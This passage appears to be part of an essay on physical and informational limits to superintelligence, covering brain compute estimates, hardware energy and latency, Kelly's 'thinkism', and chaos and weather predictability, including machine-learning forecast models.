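How much computing the brain does is very uncertain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match human performance, given the right software. He considered 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21.

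The estimates differ mainly because nobody knows how much of a neuron's activity matters. If 10^14 signals a second pass between neurons, and a computer needs ten operations to reproduce the effect of each, the total is 10^15 operations a second. It would be much higher if each neuron did complicated calculations of its own. Vinge describes the same disagreement at a 1992 workshop. One minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and another thought they might be ten billion times too weak.

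Zanichelli and colleagues report an even wider range for brain emulation, from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on how much biological detail the model includes. The brain doesn't have enough energy to carry out as many information-erasing steps of thought as the highest figures would imply. Those figures measure the work of modelling the brain's chemistry, and a machine that only had to think as well as a person might not need to do most of that work.

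Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024, performs about 2.25 × 10^15 simple operations a second and uses about 1,000 watts. The table compares it with four of Carlsmith's figures.

| Operations a second needed to match a brain | B200 chips required | Brain's work per joule, compared with the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | less than 1 | about a fifth |
| 10^15 | less than 1 | 22 times |
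| 10^17 | 44 | 2,200 times |
| 10^21 | about 440,000 | 22 million times |

If the lowest figure is right, computers are already more energy-efficient than brains, but if the highest is right, a machine would need a large power station to think at human speed. At Carlsmith's middle figure, running a human mind 10,000 times as fast would take about 4,400 chips and 4.4 megawatts, well within the capacity of a large data centre.

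This calculation assumes that the chips never wait for data. If a computer must fetch one byte from memory for each of the 10^14 signals, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed needs 10^18 bytes a second. A B200 can fetch about 8 × 10^12, so the mind would need 125,000 chips, nearly 30 times as many as the arithmetic requires. A brain avoids most of this traffic because its synapses both store and process information, and engineers are trying to build chips that do the same.

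Landauer's limit leaves a lot of room for improvement. Each operation on the B200 uses about 150 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. An operation erases many bits, but even if it erased a thousand, the chip would still use more than 100,000 times the minimum. The limit also applies only to erasing. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle avoid erasing anything by keeping its intermediate results and then running the calculation backwards to clear them. Engineers have built only small demonstrations of such machines.

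### Why a large mind is slow to act as one

*Plenty of Room Above Us* suggests that an AI could be as large as a city, since its builders could always add more circuits. They would increase its total computing power, but signals would take longer to cross the machine. A signal travelling at 10 metres a second crosses a brain 15 centimetres wide in 15 milliseconds. For a mind running 10,000 times as fast, the equivalent delay is 1.5 microseconds, in which light travels about 300 metres through an optical fibre. Such a mind could therefore fill a large building, and signals would still cross it as quickly, relative to its speed of thought, as they cross a human brain.

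A mind running at 10,000 times human speed could not spread across the planet and still think as a single mind. A signal takes at least a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth through a fibre. That would feel like 17 minutes to such a mind, and it would wait more than half an hour for an answer. The distant parts would have to think separately and exchange conclusions, as the branches of a company do, so together they would form a collective superintelligence.

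The faster a mind runs, the smaller it must be to stay as closely connected as a brain. A mind running a million times as fast as ours would have to fit within three metres. A mind can therefore be very fast or very large, but the laws of physics prevent it from being both while still thinking as a single unit.

### Kelly's argument that intelligence is finite

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, rejects the belief that intelligence can grow without limit. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that no known physical quantity is infinite. Temperature and speed have limits, he reasons, so intelligence presumably does too. He asks what evidence we have that this limit is well above human intelligence.

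The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* accepts that intelligence is finite but argues that the limit needn't be near the human level. In Kelly's own example, the limit on speed is the speed of light, which is about 24 million times as fast as the best human sprinter. The post also gives reasons to expect human intelligence to be well below the limit. Energy and wiring limit our brains, and the width of the birth canal restricts their size. People also have to combine their ideas through language, which is slower and vaguer than a direct connection between two computers could be.

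These reasons show that brains face obstacles that machines don't, but not how much further a mind could get without those obstacles, because nobody knows how much a given improvement in hardware would improve thinking. Kelly observed that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially but that its intelligence was not. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, an optimist about AI, told him that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computing. If so, progress could become too expensive long before it reached a physical limit.

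Kelly's better objection to the argument from universal computers is that it ignores time. He concludes that only living tissue will produce very human-like thought at a useful speed. But considering time can also favour computers, because one made of fast parts might run some kinds of thought far more quickly than tissue can. It also wouldn't have to think in a human way to solve the same problems.

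### What speed cannot buy

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that curing cancer takes experiments as well as thought, and that thinking about a cell can't speed up its metabolism. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help researchers choose which experiments to run, but they are faster than reality only because they leave something out, and someone has to check that the missing part doesn't matter.

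A formula that the computer designer Gene Amdahl's work inspired shows how much waiting limits the value of speed. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project, and thinking becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose a ten-year project consists of four years of thinking and six years of waiting for results. A mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast finishes the thinking in about three and a half hours, but the project still takes six years. Even if thinking made up 99 percent of the work, the project would go only 99 times as fast.

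Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is an example of how waiting can limit the benefit of faster thinking. Moderna settled on the design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. The main trial had 30,000 volunteers, and its organisers had to wait until enough of them had caught the disease by chance. Instant thinking would have saved two days on the design and perhaps some weeks of planning and analysis.

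Some of that delay came from a human decision. Researchers could have had results sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers, but most authorities considered this too dangerous at the time. A fast mind might have argued for a quicker trial, but it would have had to wait for people to consider the argument. At 10,000 times human speed, a two-second pause in a conversation would feel like five and a half hours, and a reply the next day would seem to take 27 years. Bostrom suggests that a speed superintelligence might avoid some of this waiting by working with digital objects or tiny machines, which can move much faster than large ones.

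While one experiment was running, a fast mind could also plan the next hundred and choose the most informative ones. It could run many at once if it had the laboratories. But experiments tend to become harder as a field advances. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, a physicist who studied graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalls that the first experiments needed little more than a flake of the material and a few wires. Within years, a publishable result required researchers to stack several perfect sheets and then destroy the surface beneath them without damaging the stack.

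Kelly goes too far when he says that no intelligence could work out how the body functions from the existing literature. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the fingers go numb, described patients with unusually thick blood. Other papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. The two groups didn't cite each other, but Swanson connected their findings and suggested fish oil as a treatment without doing an experiment. A small trial published in 1989 found that it helped people with the more common form of the condition. A faster reader could have made the connection sooner, but patients would still have needed to take the oil for weeks before anyone knew whether it worked.

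## Weather forecasting and limits set by the world

A mind that has to wait for a drug trial eventually learns the result, but some events may be impossible to predict, however intelligent the mind. Weather is a good test case because forecasters have checked their predictions against what happened every day for decades, and meteorologists have a theory of how far ahead anyone could ever predict it.

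### One more day every decade

A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state. A computer divides the air into boxes, each with its own temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, and uses the laws of physics to calculate how these values change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. Meteorologists score the forecast by correlating its predicted departures from normal with the real ones, usually at a height of about five kilometres, and call it useful while the correlation is above 0.6.

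*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reported that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was then as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (ThatsMaths, 2020) reports that one-week forecasts are about as accurate as three-day forecasts were in 1980.

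Better observations account for part of the gain. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which is mostly ocean and has few weather stations, used to be clearly worse than those for the north. They caught up after 1999, once forecasting centres had learned to use satellite data well. The method that made this possible took more than ten years to develop. It adjusts the estimated starting state until a short forecast from it agrees with measurements taken over several hours. Models also got better at approximating clouds and other processes smaller than a box. Faster computers allowed smaller boxes and let centres run dozens of forecasts from slightly different starting states, which shows how far to trust the result.

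Bauer and colleagues trace a bad six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 to errors in the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When researchers reran the forecast and kept that area close to its true state, the error over Europe fell by about half. Much of the original error therefore came from missing measurements, which better reasoning could only partly have replaced.

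### What better observations buy

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every day and a half. If observations become ten times more accurate, the forecast starts with a tenth of the error, which takes 3.3 doublings, or about five days, to grow back to its old starting size. Each tenfold improvement in observations therefore extends the forecast by about five days, and extending it by 30 days would require observations about a million times more accurate.

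If errors double at this rate, they must fall by 37 percent per decade for forecasts to gain one day per decade, as they have historically. Computing resources grew much faster, with the world's fastest supercomputer in 2013 more than 900 times as fast as the fastest in 2003. Weather forecasting therefore fits Chollet's picture of steady progress on exponentially growing resources better than computer chips do.

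Chaos of this kind makes prediction difficult but sets no final limit on it, since a small enough initial error always allows a longer forecast. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a set of three equations that behave in this way. In 1969 he went further and claimed that some fluids cannot be predicted beyond a fixed time, however much observations improve.

The physicist Tim Palmer explains the reasoning in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024). Errors in the position and strength of a large storm system double about every three days. Errors in the individual clouds within it double faster, errors in the small eddies within a cloud faster still, and errors at each scale spread to the larger ones. Suppose that with perfect observations, a model with boxes ten kilometres wide can predict storm systems seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes confines the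 errors to smaller scales, but there they grow twice as fast, so the gain is only three and a half days. The next halving gains half as much again, and the total is

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Three halvings bring the forecast to 13.1 days. Each halving takes about eight times as much computing, because it creates four times as many boxes and requires time steps half as long. After that, unlimited computing power could add less than a day.

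Palmer noted in 2024 that nobody had proved that the equations of fluid flow have this property. The two-week figure also predates Lorenz's argument. It comes from a 1966 report on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Later estimates of the limit are somewhat longer than two weeks.

| Method | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| Modern forecasting models started with a tenth of today's initial error (2019) | about 15 days outside the tropics |
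| Nearly identical pairs of simulations detailed enough to include storm clouds (2018–2020) | 17 days outside the tropics, more than 20 within them |
| Averages of many forecasts (2015) | about 23 days |

The horizon also depends on what is being forecast. Bauer and colleagues put it at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for dangerous weather, about a month for large weather patterns and about a season for unusual states of the global circulation. Good forecasts of the large-scale flow are now useful for nine or ten days. If the estimates for single forecasts are right, a perfect forecaster could extend that range, but not double it, and would need much better measurements as well as better reasoning.

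### Models that learn from past weather

Since 2022, neural networks have changed weather forecasting faster than anything in the preceding decades. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, contain no equations of physics. They learned from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours later, and they make longer forecasts by using each prediction as the input for the next. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models beat the best physics-based models on a wide range of common measures with a tiny fraction of the computation. They still fail on extreme events unlike any in their training data.

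Their success refuted an estimate that forecasting from past data would need about 10^30 years of records. The estimate assumed a forecaster who finds a past day that closely matches today and predicts that the same weather will follow, so it applied only to that method, though people had taken it as a limit on learning from data in general. A network that learns how weather changes needs far less data, because it can apply what it learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm in another.

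The networks also lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so the networks learn the average effect of those motions on the large-scale weather but not the errors that grow from them. Pangu-Weather has versions that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version showed error growth more like a physical model's but was useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that drop may come from errors accumulating over 24 times as many steps. But the group found the same trade-off in a simple artificial system, where networks also given the small, fast variables predicted the large ones less well.

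A redesign therefore made forecasts more accurate with less computation, though the new model represents the atmosphere less faithfully. This doesn't show that Lorenz's horizon is wrong, because a model without rapid small-scale error growth can't be used to test whether the real atmosphere has it.

### Skill at four weeks, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit more directly. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeated these steps:

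1. Run a GraphCast forecast from the best available estimate of the starting state.
2. Compare the forecast with the weather that followed.
3. Calculate how to change the starting state slightly so that the forecast fits better, and run it again.
4. Once the fit is good for the first two days, extend the period by three days and continue.

The improved starting states cut the error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. The researchers extended the forecasts to 32 days in 61 cases, and those stayed useful for 27.5 days. The changes to the starting states were about as small as the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

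Nobody can use this method to forecast, because step 2 requires knowing the weather of the coming weeks. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that starting states exist from which a model can follow the real weather for a month. They infer that the atmosphere is probably predictable for at least that long at large scales. Durran and Gingrich (2014) provide some independent support, since they found that errors in the large-scale pattern may often limit regional forecasts, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest scales alone.

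But the altered starting states may also have made up for GraphCast's own mistakes, as a golfer whose shots pull left can hit the target by aiming right. If so, they should help another model less. The altered states reduced Pangu-Weather's error at four days by 21 percent and GraphCast's by 62 percent. Part of this gap arose because Pangu-Weather couldn't use all the altered information.

The same researchers tested this explanation in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, November 2026). They kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast's parameters to fit each ten-day period. This reduced the error by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent from changing the starting state and 80 percent from changing both. A close fit to past weather therefore doesn't show whether the starting state or the model caused the error.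 They now doubt that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit, because the method may have fitted chance features of each month.

Part of the improvement seems to be real. When the researchers accepted changes to the starting state only if Pangu-Weather's forecast also improved, its errors over ten days fell by 21 percent, compared with 14 percent without this check. But both models learned from the same reconstructed weather, so they may share some errors.

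### Heninger's argument

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts and Aysja Johnson (2023) apply chaos theory to intelligence in general. They give two reasons why a task may leave little room to outperform people. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. They argue that predicting chaotic systems belongs to the second group. Every measurement has limited precision, and quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Chaos enlarges that uncertainty until it affects things we can see.

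In pinball, for example, one investigation found that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Even if someone knew the position to within the width of an atom, the uncertainty would exceed a centimetre after 12 collisions, and no amount of thinking could recover the lost information.

Forecasters can often predict statistics even when they can't predict individual events. They can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, for example, but they can say how often it rains there in July. Heninger and Johnson accept this, and grant that a superintelligence might find patterns we have missed. They add that in some chaotic systems even the statistics change unpredictably.

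*Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests that the human brain is partly chaotic, since single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically. This would make people harder to predict, and perhaps harder to manipulate. It might also make a brain emulation much harder to build, if the builders had to model neurons down to their proteins. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows whether chaos at those scales affects what a person does. A reader in the LessWrong discussion objected to the point about building minds, arguing that whatever allows people to reach the Moon must work reliably, so it can't depend on the unpredictable details of chaos, and that a machine that needed some randomness could use a random number generator. The objection is sound for a machine that only has to think well. It leaves open whether a copy of a particular person would make the same choices as the original,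 though even the original might choose differently if the same situation were repeated.

### Acting without a forecast

Most of the replies accept that prediction has limits but deny that those limits restrict achievement to the same degree. People can build a roof without knowing next month's weather. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, and so doesn't have to predict a long series of collisions. Another reader suggested asking a superintelligence for plans that work however the unpredictable parts turn out.

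Chaos can even help someone who wants to control a system, because a small push has a large effect. In 1985 a NASA spacecraft called ISEE-3 became the first to visit a comet, although it had little fuel left. Engineers had steered it through a region where the gravity of the Earth, the Moon and the Sun makes orbits chaotic, so small corrections changed its path greatly.

Steering still requires some prediction, since the controller must know what each push will do. Several readers pointed out that control of a chaotic system lasts only as long as someone keeps correcting it. If errors double every day and a half, they grow by about 60 percent a day, so a controller who measures and corrects daily may be able to manage them indefinitely. A controller who can act only once loses control within weeks. People can also resist being steered, for example by making choices at random.

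*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a post on the same forum, objects that if chaos made planning impossible, people couldn't plan either. Chaos would put a ceiling near the human level only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and according to the post, there is no reason to believe they have. Heninger and Johnson don't claim this, since they accept that many tasks leave ample room to improve on human performance. Chaos is also often too slow to matter. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but errors in predicting them take about ten million years to grow tenfold, so astronomers can calculate eclipses centuries ahead. Proving theorems and writing software don't require forecasting a chaotic system, though some of these problems are exponentially hard.

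The limit on how well anyone can forecast elections and wars is much less certain than the limit for weather. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting such events. They think that most of the remaining error is "irreducible" and that people are already close to the limit. They may be right, but nobody has equations for politics that could simulate two nearly identical elections and show how fast they diverge. In weather forecasting, a large part of the error in 1980 turned out to be reducible.

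Smith takes seriously the idea that individual intelligence has diminishing returns, but he gives reasons why machines could still achieve a great deal. Anyone with enough chips can run more copies of a machine intelligence, and the copies could improve a factory by trying thousands of small changes, which requires little foresight. He also suggests that some phenomena follow what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but stable enough for a machine to use. Language is his main example, and he wonders whether turbulent air might be another. The learned weather models fit this description fairly well, since they capture the average effect of clouds and eddies without anyone having written a rule for it.
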